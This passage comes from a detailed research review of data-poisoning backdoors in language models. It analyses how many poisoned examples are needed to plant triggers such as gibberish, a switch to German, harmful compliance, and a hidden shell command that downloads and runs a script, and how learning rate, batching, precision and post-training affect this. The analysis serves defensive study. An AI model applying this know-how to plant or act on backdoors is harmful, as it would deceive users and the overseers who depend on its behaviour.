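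The log log n dependence is also weaker evidence than it looks. The equation had to be the simplest one containing all three quantities, so n would appear in it whether or not the data showed that n mattered. The data also couldn't distinguish this form from others. At 10,000 examples the formula gives a count of 34.6, and a straight line in log n through the same endpoints gives 34.2. Souly and colleagues could not have detected that difference, because they varied the count in steps of ten near the threshold, with two or three runs at most settings. The formula also gives a success rate of 2/n at k = 0, which implies that a model trained without any poison would switch to German a hundred times less often if it had a hundred times as much clean training data. There is no reason to expect this.

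Their other two formulas have problems of their own. The one for Llama is

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^k}$$

which can never exceed 86%, although the model described above reached 96%. For an 80% success rate it gives about 30 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 34 at n = 100,000. The one for Pythia leaves out n altogether, in spite of the selection rule, and reaches 80% at k ≈ 3.2. Three poisoned texts can't be the right reading. In a separate experiment, four batches consisting entirely of poisoned texts were enough for a high success rate, so k here seems to count whole batches of 1,024 texts. On that reading, the formula gives about 3,300 texts.

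Souly and colleagues warn that many functions would fit about as well as theirs, and that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. The evidence that clean data matters little comes directly from the runs and doesn't depend on the formula.

### Learning rate and batches

The learning rate controls how far training moves a model's weights at each step. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples at different learning rates, keeping the switch to German as the target behavior. When they lowered the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90. This 4.5-fold increase was larger than the effect of a hundredfold change in the amount of data, which changed the count by less than a factor of two. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

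Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth multiplied the number of poisoned examples needed by about 4. If the backdoor required a fixed total movement of the weights, the number would have risen 16-fold, so the backdoor needed less total movement when the steps were smaller.

The number of poisoned texts needed also depends on how they are distributed across batches, the groups of texts a model processes before each update to its weights. In the Pythia runs, which used batches of 1,024 texts, Souly and colleagues poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, with poisoned texts making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. Putting more poisoned texts in each poisoned batch raised the number needed, but the spacing between poisoned batches had little effect.

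They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. All the examples in a batch are processed with the same model weights, so 500 similar poisoned examples in one batch produce only one combined update. Fifty examples in fifty separate batches produce fifty updates, and each can correct the error left by the previous ones. Most optimizers for language models also rescale each update, so 500 examples that agree don't move the weights 500 times as far as one would.

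Denser batches needed more poisoned texts but slightly fewer steps, which puts the results between two simpler cases. If only the number of texts mattered, the model would need the same number at 10% density as at 50%. If only the number of steps mattered, and the model needed ten, for example, it would take about 1,020 poisoned texts at 10% density and 5,120 at 50%.

This could explain why real attacks take dozens or hundreds of examples even though a single document can contain all the information in the behavior. The repetition gives training enough steps to adjust the weights. The same idea would also explain why clean data matters so little. Clean batches between the poisoned ones don't reduce the number of poisoned steps, and the model keeps most of what it learned from those steps unless the clean data counteracts the backdoor.

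Souly and colleagues expect the packing effect to be irrelevant to realistic attacks, where poisoned documents are so rare that a batch seldom contains many. That is reasonable for an attacker who publishes web pages, but the effect matters a great deal when comparing experiments, because researchers often use a high density of poisoned examples to save computing time.

### Order and later clean training

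In the experiments so far, the poisoned examples were mostly spread evenly over training. Souly and colleagues also tried putting all of them at the beginning or end of Llama's fine-tuning. Spreading them evenly worked best, and putting them at the beginning mostly failed because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

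Poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning worked well when there were 100 or more. Twenty were too few at the end but enough at the beginning, which is odd, since one would expect the most recent training to have the greatest effect. Fewer were needed at the end after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000, so clean fine-tuning seems to make the model harder to poison afterward. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation. This effect of clean fine-tuning is an exception to their general finding that the amount of clean data doesn't change the number of poisoned examples needed. When they let the learning rate fall during fine-tuning, as is common, poison at the end became much less effective, presumably because the last steps were so small.

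They found no such effect in pretraining. They took copies of Pythia that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, then trained all three at the same learning rate on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. Each copy reached a high success rate after about four batches, despite the fourfold difference in earlier clean training.

Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia. All the models started with a success rate near 100%, but how fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Training aimed at the behavior itself weakened the backdoor much faster. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, about 100 examples brought the success rate below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The poison counts in this section are the numbers needed to install a backdoor,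 and the number needed for it to survive later training could be much higher.

### Do later experiments agree?

*The 'Sure' Trap* (late 2025) said that earlier research on backdoors in fine-tuning had regularly found small numbers of poisoned examples, often tens, to be enough. This claim is not a replication, because it comes from a reading of the literature that includes Souly and colleagues' own results.

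Work on agents also supports the importance of the count, but the numbers differ. In 161 fine-tuning runs, Pallakonda and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determined whether a model learned a hidden tool call. No model learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports five single-seed runs with 250 poisoned pretraining documents, in which no backdoor worked when tested after clean post-training.

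The most serious complication comes from Clarke and colleagues, whose main experiment also used a switch to German. Each of their poisoned examples is a list of numbers, with no German in it, written by a copy of the model instructed to answer everything in German. A second copy learns to answer in German by training on these lists. Qwen3-8B never answered in German when fine-tuned on 5,000 such lists alone. When fine-tuned on the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 clean ones, it answered 72% of triggered prompts in German. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave 0%.

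A count is therefore not always enough. But when the training set does contain similar clean examples, the backdoor again needs a minimum number of poisoned ones. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 produced a weak backdoor, and 1,500 raised the average success rate to 70% by the end of training.

More clean data can also weaken the attack when the number of poisoned lists is near this minimum, but it matters little when the number is well above it. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs reached peak success rates of 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak success rate stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists.

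Clarke and colleagues' tests of batch size don't fit the gradient-step hypothesis either. They trained on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists for ten epochs, or passes over the data. The table shows their results and an estimate of how many gradient steps included at least one poisoned list.

| Batch size | Average poisoned lists per batch | Steps with poison, estimated | Highest success rate in each of three runs |
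|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 4,800 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 64 | 0.32 | 4,300 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 128 | 0.64 | 3,700 | 30%, 0%, 0% |
| 256 | 1.27 | 2,800 | 24%, 2%, 24% |

The smallest batches failed completely, though they should have worked best if poisoned steps were what mattered. The signal in each list may be so faint that a poisoned list has an effect only when another follows soon after. Clarke and colleagues don't have an explanation, and their mathematical model doesn't include batch size. Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples show the payload openly, so their hypothesis may still be right for direct poison.

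Another result from Clarke and colleagues is more consistent with it. Models trained for one pass over 50,000 different poisoned lists, mixed with a million clean ones, reached an average success rate of 84%. Models trained for ten passes over 5,000 poisoned lists, mixed with 100,000 clean ones, reached 72% in one set of runs and 77% in another. Both groups trained for about 8,200 steps. The success rate seems to depend on how often the model trains on poisoned examples rather than on how many different ones there are, so a count from a run with ten epochs isn't comparable with one from a single pass.

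### Can these counts rank behaviors by complexity?

The table shows why we can't conclude that behaviors with higher counts are more complex.

| Target behavior | Model and training | How the model met the poison | Poison count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch | Scattered over the whole run | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Switch to German | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | One example per step | 50 to 90, or 20 at a high learning rate |
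| Switch to German | Pythia 6.9B, resumed pretraining | 1,024 texts per step | About 4,100 |
| Switch to German | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning | Number lists without any German, each seen ten times | About 500 for a weak backdoor |
| Harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning | Scattered among clean examples | 100 gave 96% in one model |

Three of the counts are for a switch to German, and they range from 20 to about 4,100 poisoned examples, a factor of around 200. The target behavior is the same in all three, so its complexity can't explain the difference. Going by the GPT-3.5-turbo result, German would be easier to plant than gibberish, but going by the Pythia result, it would be much harder.

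The measures of success differ as well. The gibberish counts use a rise of 50 in perplexity, which is a low bar, while the German counts for GPT-3.5-turbo are for an 80% success rate. A poisoned gibberish document has 1,680 tokens on average and a poisoned Pythia text has 300 tokens of German, so one example isn't the same amount of training in both cases.

The closest to a fair comparison is between harmful compliance and responding in German, both tested in GPT-3.5-turbo. But Souly and colleagues give a numerical range only for German. For harmful compliance, they report that GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but they couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning works. Even with a number for each behavior, the comparison would be hard to interpret. The harmful-compliance data included a refusal for every poisoned example, and safety training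 had already taught the model not to comply with harmful requests, whereas nothing had taught it to avoid German. A higher count for harmful compliance could come from that resistance, even if the behavior takes few bits to specify.

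## Do behaviors with more varied outputs need more poisoned examples?

Gibberish is about as varied as text can be, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that produces it. The hidden tool call in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues is one fixed command, yet no model learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show that variety makes a behavior easier to plant, but they do show that low variety doesn't guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples will be enough. Whether a more varied behavior needs more poisoned examples should depend on where the variety comes from.

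### Three sources of variety

Outputs can vary because they are random, like gibberish, or because they follow from the input, as a copy of the user's prompt does and a translation mostly does. They can also vary because the behavior contains many independent items, such as 1,000 arbitrary question-answer pairs.

Entropy splits along the same lines. Let Y be the output once the backdoor is active, X the input, and R the rule that the poisoned examples have to teach. For a pretrained model that doesn't yet know R,

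$$H(Y) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;R \mid X) + H(Y \mid X,R)$$

The first term is the part of the output that the model can already predict from the input. The second is the additional part that it could predict if it were also given the rule. The third is the randomness that remains given both the input and the rule.

| Output | Predictable from the input | Added by the rule | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 tokens of gibberish | None | A few bits | About 11,400 bits |
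| A copy of the prompt | Nearly all | A few bits | None |
| An answer in German | Most of the content | Under 7 bits | The free choice of wording |
| One answer from the table of pairs | None | About 10 bits, new for each question | None |

The poisoned examples must supply only the bits that the rule adds. These can't exceed the entropy of R, so if R is a choice among 100 languages, they stay under 7 bits however long the German answer is. In the table of pairs, each new question adds another 10 bits. By this reasoning, random or computed variety shouldn't raise the poison count much, but independent content can.

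### How much gibberish does a model have to see?

Souly and colleagues put an average of about 650 random tokens into each poisoned document. Their 250 documents therefore contain about 162,500 draws from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, or 0.81 draws per token. The share of the vocabulary that never comes up is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{200{,}000}\right)^{162{,}500} \approx e^{-0.81} \approx 44\%$$

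About 89,000 tokens never appear in the poisoned data, and another 72,000 appear only once. A learner needs to see each token roughly 100 times to estimate its frequency to within about 10%, which takes 20 million draws, or more than 30,000 documents.

A model that learned gibberish by counting tokens would need over 100 times as much poison as it got. But a network can produce uniform noise without counting anything. Its last layer gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities, so equal scores give equal probabilities. Training on a token raises that token's score and lowers the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token j the probability p_j, the average push on its score over many random draws is proportional to

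$$\frac{1}{V} - p_j$$

This lowers the scores of tokens to which the model assigns high probability and slightly raises the rest. Each random token has roughly the same effect, with some noise, so a single document provides about 650 examples of the behavior. That would explain how a model could learn a behavior with enormous output entropy from few poisoned documents, although nobody has checked whether the poisoned models learned it this way.

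Output could also pass the test while being much less random than uniform noise. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the next token seems to be drawn from. It is 200,000 for tokens drawn uniformly from this vocabulary, but Souly and colleagues required a rise of only 50.

That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the trained models evidently split text into smaller tokens than those drawn at random. A poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, but contains only about 650 random draws and at most 1,000 characters of ordinary text. If the ordinary text is about 125 tokens, the 11,400 random bits are spread over some 1,550 tokens, at 7.4 bits per token. If the scoring model splits text the same way, perfect gibberish would then have a perplexity of at least about 170 on average, which is still more than three times the required rise.

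A model could even pass by repeating one memorized random string after every trigger, because a scoring model that had never seen the string would assign it as low a probability as fresh gibberish. The score therefore measures little more than whether the text breaks down after the trigger. The experiment is good evidence of how many documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish, but weak evidence of how many it takes to teach a particular distribution.

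### Collapse and targeted shift

After what Souly and colleagues call a collapse, the model's output no longer has to make sense. A targeted shift such as the switch to German is different because only the language changes, and the model must still write grammatical text that fits the context. Souly and colleagues added the German experiments partly because targeted shifts might allow more potent attacks.

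Collapses all need little of the model's ordinary ability to write, but their outputs range from fixed to highly varied. Besides gibberish, the paper's appendix counts two other known backdoors as collapses, one that makes a model repeat its prompt and one that makes it always print the same hostile sentence. The fixed sentence has zero entropy, copied prompts are as varied as the prompts themselves, and gibberish is close to maximum entropy.

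A collapse might take fewer poisoned examples for that reason, but we can't tell from the results because no model in the study received both payloads under the same training conditions.

The German test also scored each output as a success or failure, depending on whether it switched language, so a model that answered every triggered prompt with the same German sentence would have scored 100%. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers had the model itself translate the answers, to keep the German as close as possible to what it would naturally write. The model therefore had little to learn from the examples except when to change language. Learning this took 50 to 90 examples, but the model could already write varied German without them.

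### A payload of one word

*The 'Sure' Trap* tested a payload with no variety. Each poisoned example was a harmful request containing a trigger, answered with the same single word of agreement. The training sets also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, and the rest were ordinary instructions. After fine-tuning, the researchers measured how often the model began its reply with that word and how often it went on to give a harmful answer, which no training example had shown.

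| Model | Training examples | Poison count at which the one-word reply became nearly universal | Harmful answers to triggered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 50 | 60% to 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 and 2,500 | About 50 | About 0% |

The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed with the size of the data set or the model, although the data covered only a tenfold range, compared with the hundredfold range that Souly and colleagues covered. This number is also not clearly lower than the numbers for varied payloads. GPT-3.5-turbo needed about 50 examples for one word and 50 to 90 for answers in German. The learning rate alone can change the number by more than that difference, and the two studies didn't use the same fine-tuning settings on this model. Still, if output entropy greatly increased the number of examples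 needed, a single word should have required far fewer than paragraphs of German.

The two studies can be compared more closely on Llama-3.1-8B. Both fine-tuned it for one pass at the same learning rate, with one refusal for every poisoned example, and apparently took their harmless instructions from the same collection. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples that each contained a different, complete harmful answer. Their fitted formula is flawed, but according to it about 30 such examples were enough for an 80% success rate, compared with about 50 for the one-word version. So the behavior with more varied outputs needed no more poisoned examples, and perhaps fewer.

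That would make sense, because a full answer demonstrates the behavior the test measures, while the one-word reply leaves the model to produce it on its own. But the studies used different harmful questions and had few runs at each setting, so a gap between 30 and 50 could easily be noise.

*The 'Sure' Trap* also includes a variation in which the same one-word payload needed three times as many poisoned examples. When the researchers removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless prompts, the one-word reply became universal only above about 150 poisoned examples. Output variety can't explain the increase, because the output was identical. One possible reason is that the model now had to generalize from harmless prompts to the harmful ones in the test. Another is that the training data no longer included refusals, which had shown the model how to respond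 to similar requests without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same task and format can help a model identify the trigger. In either case, the number of poisoned examples needed with one set of clean data may not apply to another.

### Variety that no example demonstrates

Llama's harmful answers were long and varied by request, but none of them appeared in the poisoned examples. The model could already write such answers, and the examples only taught it when to stop refusing. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the one-word reply just as reliably but wrote nothing after it. The amount of varied behavior that a small set of examples can produce therefore depends on the model's earlier training. The Llama models also answered up to about 15% of requests harmfully without the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't account for all of their harmful answers.

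Betley, Cocola and colleagues took this idea further in 2025, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century, for instance describing the telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they wrote 90 harmless biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler but don't individually identify him. A model fine-tuned on these details adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned, including on subjects the details didn't cover.

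A persona affects the answer to nearly any question, so its outputs are almost unlimited in variety. But the rule "answer as this historical figure would" is short for a model that already knows about the person. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, which 90 details can easily supply. Fewer might have been enough, since 90 is the size of the data set and not a measured minimum.

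Betley and colleagues call a backdoor inductive if the model learns both the trigger and the target behavior by generalizing, instead of memorizing them from examples. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of a film character who is a villain in the original film but a hero in a sequel. When the prompt gave the year as that of the original, the model adopted the villain's goals. No training example paired this trigger with this behavior, so the number of poisoned examples, in the usual sense, was zero. The model made the connection using what it had learned about the films. An attacker therefore doesn't have to demonstrate all the variety in a behavior if the model can infer the rest from the examples and what it has already learned.

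### Four objectives at the same poison rate

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), compared payloads with different kinds of variety. The researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots, using only clean data, and checked which attacks had survived. All four attacks used 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

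| Objective | Source of the variety | Result after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Random | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt | Copied from the input | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Answering harmful requests | Computed from the request | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favoring one product or false fact over another | 100 separate comparisons | Survived |

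The last attack has no trigger and changes the model's answers for every user, so it isn't a backdoor. Variety doesn't explain which of the other three attacks failed, because copied prompts vary from one user to the next and the copying attack still survived the chatbot training. That training included examples of safe behavior, which directly discourage complying with harmful requests but not producing gibberish or copying prompts. Zhang and colleagues also found that the trigger often made the model's replies to harmful requests incoherent, and they suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behavior.

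The study's best-known figure is a much lower rate, 0.001%. Zhang and colleagues tested only the gibberish (denial-of-service) attack below 0.1%, although the abstract's phrase "simple attacks like denial-of-service" can suggest that several objectives survived at 0.001%. Gibberish had a clear effect at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. These runs don't show whether copying or false beliefs would have needed more poison than gibberish, since all three survived at the only rate they shared.

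The study also could not separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned tokens, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens, and 0.0001% always meant 100,000. When Souly and colleagues later varied the amount of data, 250 documents (420,000 tokens) worked at every size and 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed. Both token counts fall between the two amounts in the earlier study, so the studies agree about gibberish when poison is measured in tokens, even though one tested the models after chatbot training and the other before. The later work changed the interpretation of the threshold from a share of the data to a number of documents.

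The 2024 results can also be roughly compared with results for a payload that doesn't vary. Hu and colleagues likewise pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, including one with 4 billion parameters, and followed this with clean post-training to produce an agent that runs commands. Their payload was a fixed command. With 0.01% of the tokens poisoned, the gibberish payload worked about as well as it had at 0.1%, but the fixed command appeared on 0.8% of triggered prompts, even though the agent had 32 attempts at each prompt and needed only one to succeed. With 0.0005% poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the fixed command appeared on 1.4%. Each of these low-rate results comes from a single run, which is probably why the smaller amount of poison looks slightly more effective.

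The payload also stayed the same in their other experiments, but the success rate varied widely. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string inside an unrelated task, and on 92.7% when it was an ordinary file path in the user's own request. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Sample conversations that demonstrated the rule with the same trigger gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues also varied the topic and style of the poisoned documents to help the association carry over to new situations, so a payload with no variety may still need varied examples.

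A backdoor may be less likely to survive agent training than chatbot training, and the prompts and poisoned documents also differed. But the two payloads also differ in how many outputs count as correct. Almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, while the command must be nearly exact because one wrong character in the address can make it useless. Length may also make a payload harder to implant, even when the output never varies. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, reports that ordinary data poisoning at a 1% rate succeeded only 24% of the time with a fixed 36-token payload.

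## Do more exactly specified behaviors need more poisoned examples?

A behavior can be exact in its payload, which has to match a particular string such as a shell command, or in its condition, which has to separate triggered inputs from others that look almost the same. Two studies from 2026 each planted one fixed command as the payload in agents that run shell commands. Pallakonda and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, and Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data. Both groups needed many more poisoned examples than researchers had needed for simpler behaviors.

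### How many examples does a date-triggered command take?

Pallakonda and colleagues took conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running shell commands, and made two copies of each. In the poisoned copy, the system date falls in the trigger year and the assistant runs the same extra command every time. The clean copy is identical except that the date falls in one of six earlier years and the assistant doesn't run the extra command.

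A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on all 3,181 pairs ran the extra command on 99.6% of triggered requests and 0.3% of untriggered ones. To find out how much of this data the attack needed, the researchers did 161 runs with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model ran the command on at least 90% of 1,000 new triggered requests.

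Sixty-three runs met this standard. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met it, even when poison made up as much as 49% of the data. Success became common starting at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

The threshold isn't sharp, however. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed and ended with almost the same training loss. Two of the models ran the command on more than 99% of triggered requests, one on 88.6% and one on 23.1%. Half of these runs therefore failed by the 90% standard, even though they used well over twice the minimum number of poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues decline to estimate a success probability for any one setting, because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

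They conclude that the count decides whether the backdoor installs, not the share. One of their arguments is that grouping the runs by poisoned share gives no steady trend:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15% to 25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25% to 35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35% to 45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45% to 55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55% to 65% | 17 of 20 |
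| Over 65% | 4 of 4 |

This argument is weak. Success rises with the share at every step but one, and the dip from 46% to 35% could easily be chance because the lower group has only 17 runs.

Comparing data sets of different sizes with the same poisoned share gives better evidence. With 795 clean examples, a 30% share means about 340 poisoned ones, and no run with so few succeeded. With 3,181 clean examples, the same share means about 1,360, a range where success was common. But every run made two passes over its data in batches of 32, so the smaller set would give about 71 weight updates and the larger one about 284. Part of the apparent effect of the number of poisoned examples may therefore come from longer training.

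### What keeps the command tied to the date?

Pallakonda and colleagues report a second threshold, for precision. The installed backdoors mostly stayed inactive on requests without the trigger when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but mostly failed to stay inactive when poisoned examples were the majority. This suggests that installation depends on the number of poisoned examples, while precision depends on their ratio to clean ones.

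Greedy decoding may explain the boundary at one to one. The researchers tested these models with this method, in which a model always picks the most likely next token. A model that has learned the extra command but ignores the date will give the command a probability close to the poisoned share of its training data. If that share is 40%, the model is more likely to leave the command out than include it, so under greedy decoding it never runs the command and the backdoor counts as a failure. If the share is 60%, the model runs the command on every request, and the backdoor counts as installed but imprecise. So when poisoned examples are in the minority, a model is very unlikely to pass the 90% test unless it has learned the date, and nearly all the backdoors that pass will be precise.

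By the same reasoning, 750 may be the number of examples needed to learn the condition, and the payload may need far fewer. The smallest clean set had 795 examples, so poisoned examples were a minority in every run that used fewer than 750 of them. A model that had learned the command perfectly but not the date would have failed all of these runs. Training on, say, 400 poisoned and 200 clean examples would test whether the payload needs fewer. If the model then ran the command on every request, it would have learned the payload from 400 examples or fewer.

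Grouping the installed backdoors by the number of clean examples shows another pattern:

| Clean examples | Installed backdoors | Fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests | Median rate on untriggered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With at least 1,988 clean examples, 34 of 35 backdoors were precise, compared with 4 of 28 with fewer. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples separates the backdoors less well, since 31 of 36 were precise when poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones and 7 of 27 when they did. These totals imply that at least three backdoors with 1,988 or more clean examples stayed precise even though poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, and that at least four with fewer clean examples fired too often even though poisoned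 examples didn't outnumber clean ones.

This split has its own problems, since it uses a cutoff picked after seeing the results, and 23 of the 35 backdoors come from the largest clean set, where poisoned examples could not outnumber clean ones. Still, the sweep fits another explanation at least as well as a pure ratio rule. In that explanation, the model needs enough examples of both kinds to learn the date condition, perhaps 1,000 poisoned and 2,000 clean, and the ratio determines what it does when it hasn't learned the condition.

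The condition is exact but short to describe. Suppose the model has to pick out the year from 1,000 features of the prompt, which takes about 10 bits, and then pick one of the seven years in the data, which takes another 2.8. That gives 7,000 possible rules, for which the learning-theory bound for 90% accuracy is about 120 examples. The models needed several times more, counting either kind of example alone. Kaneko's experiments had already shown that a condition with a short description can be hard for a network to find.

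Every poisoned example uses the same year, so the examples don't specify whether later years should also be triggers. The precision figures hold only for greedy decoding. When sampling was much more random, the model trained on all the pairs showed the backdoor behavior on about 3% of prompts without the trigger, up from 0.3%.

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a safety classifier did not change with the size of the data set. The number was about eight times higher when the backdoor had to ignore near-miss triggers.

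Precision doesn't always require this many examples. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor in Pythia barely responded to phrases resembling the trigger, even though the model had trained only on poisoned and ordinary texts. A phrase absent from ordinary text is easy to pick out. In Pallakonda and colleagues' data, every prompt contains a date and only the date's value determines whether the backdoor should activate, so every clean example is a near miss.

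### One payload, two triggers

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with five passes over about 144,000 examples, then with preference training on safety, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 responses contained the payload.

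The poisoned documents in the main runs stated the rule in ordinary prose. These are the average results of three runs each, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0% to 3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) |

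In each row, both triggers have the same payload, poison rate and model size, so none of these can explain why one trigger works so much better. Allowing 32 attempts understates the gap. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string.

A more exact condition might make a backdoor harder to plant. The rare string is one fixed sequence, while the file path can be any path that contains a certain name. After the first stage of post-training, the largest models responded to 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents, so they had learned the general pattern.

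But Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different requests. The rare string appeared in requests for routine jobs, such as finding files or checking logs, and the researchers had removed any that asked to download or install something. The file path appeared in requests for help setting something up. The payload downloads a script and runs it, which is a more plausible way to set up software than to find a file. Given a model of how people use shells, the payload therefore takes fewer bits to specify after a setup request than after a routine one.

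Hu and colleagues also gave both sets of requests to unpoisoned models, which never produced the payload. This control shows that the backdoor comes from the poison, but not that the two sets are equally favorable to the attack. The payload includes the attacker's web address, which an unpoisoned model could not produce even if it were likely to download a script.

The results for the rare string also suggest that the request matters. One of the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command in 4.0% of attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. If every attempt had the same 4.0% chance, about 73% of prompts would have had at least one success, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of requests.

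Where the rare string appears in the prompt made little difference. At the largest size, average success was 12.5% when Hu and colleagues inserted it at a random place in the request and 10.5% when they put it in a block of added context. They did not put both triggers into the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the triggers themselves.

### Do the smaller doses support a constant count?

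Hu and colleagues also trained models with fewer poisoned documents. For these runs they scaled the amount of pretraining data roughly in proportion to each model's parameters, as Souly and colleagues had done. The table gives success after all post-training, again with 32 attempts per prompt. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Model and pretraining tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
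|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | – | – |

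With 50,000 poisoned documents, success rises from 0.6% to 20.8% and then drops to 0.8% as the corpus grows and the poison rate falls from 0.07% to 0.025% to 0.01%. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poison rate explains this on its own. The number is the same in all three cases, so the results should be similar if only that mattered, while a falling poison rate should lower success each time.

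Chance differences between runs may be the main reason. The 20.8% is higher than all three results for the same model size in the main experiment, which reached at most 9.4% with about ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poison rate. With this much variation, one run per setting is too few to show how success depends on the amount of poison.

More runs with the same design would still not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Testing this requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the model and the number of poisoned documents fixed. In the study, any two runs that differ in corpus size also differ in model size or in the number of poisoned documents.

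The file-path trigger worked far better, but the gap between the doses tested is even larger. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues tried it with 250 documents, which gave 0% success, and with 0.1% of the corpus, which gave 92.7%. The smaller doses work out to about 200 tokens per document, so 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is about 500,000 documents. The number needed for reliable success could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

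Document length also affects the comparison with Souly and colleagues, whose attack worked with 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with 168,000. A set of 250 documents from Hu and colleagues has only about 50,000 tokens, so the zeros in the 250-document column don't show that the fixed command needs more poison than gibberish did.

The run with 2,500 poisoned documents is a fairer comparison because it used about 500,000 poisoned tokens (0.0005% of 100 billion), slightly more than Souly and colleagues used. That much poisoned text was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish, but it made the agent produce the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents or tokens that works for gibberish therefore isn't sufficient for this attack. However, the payload wasn't the only difference, since Hu and colleagues also put the model through clean post-training before testing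 it.

### Which difference explains the counts?

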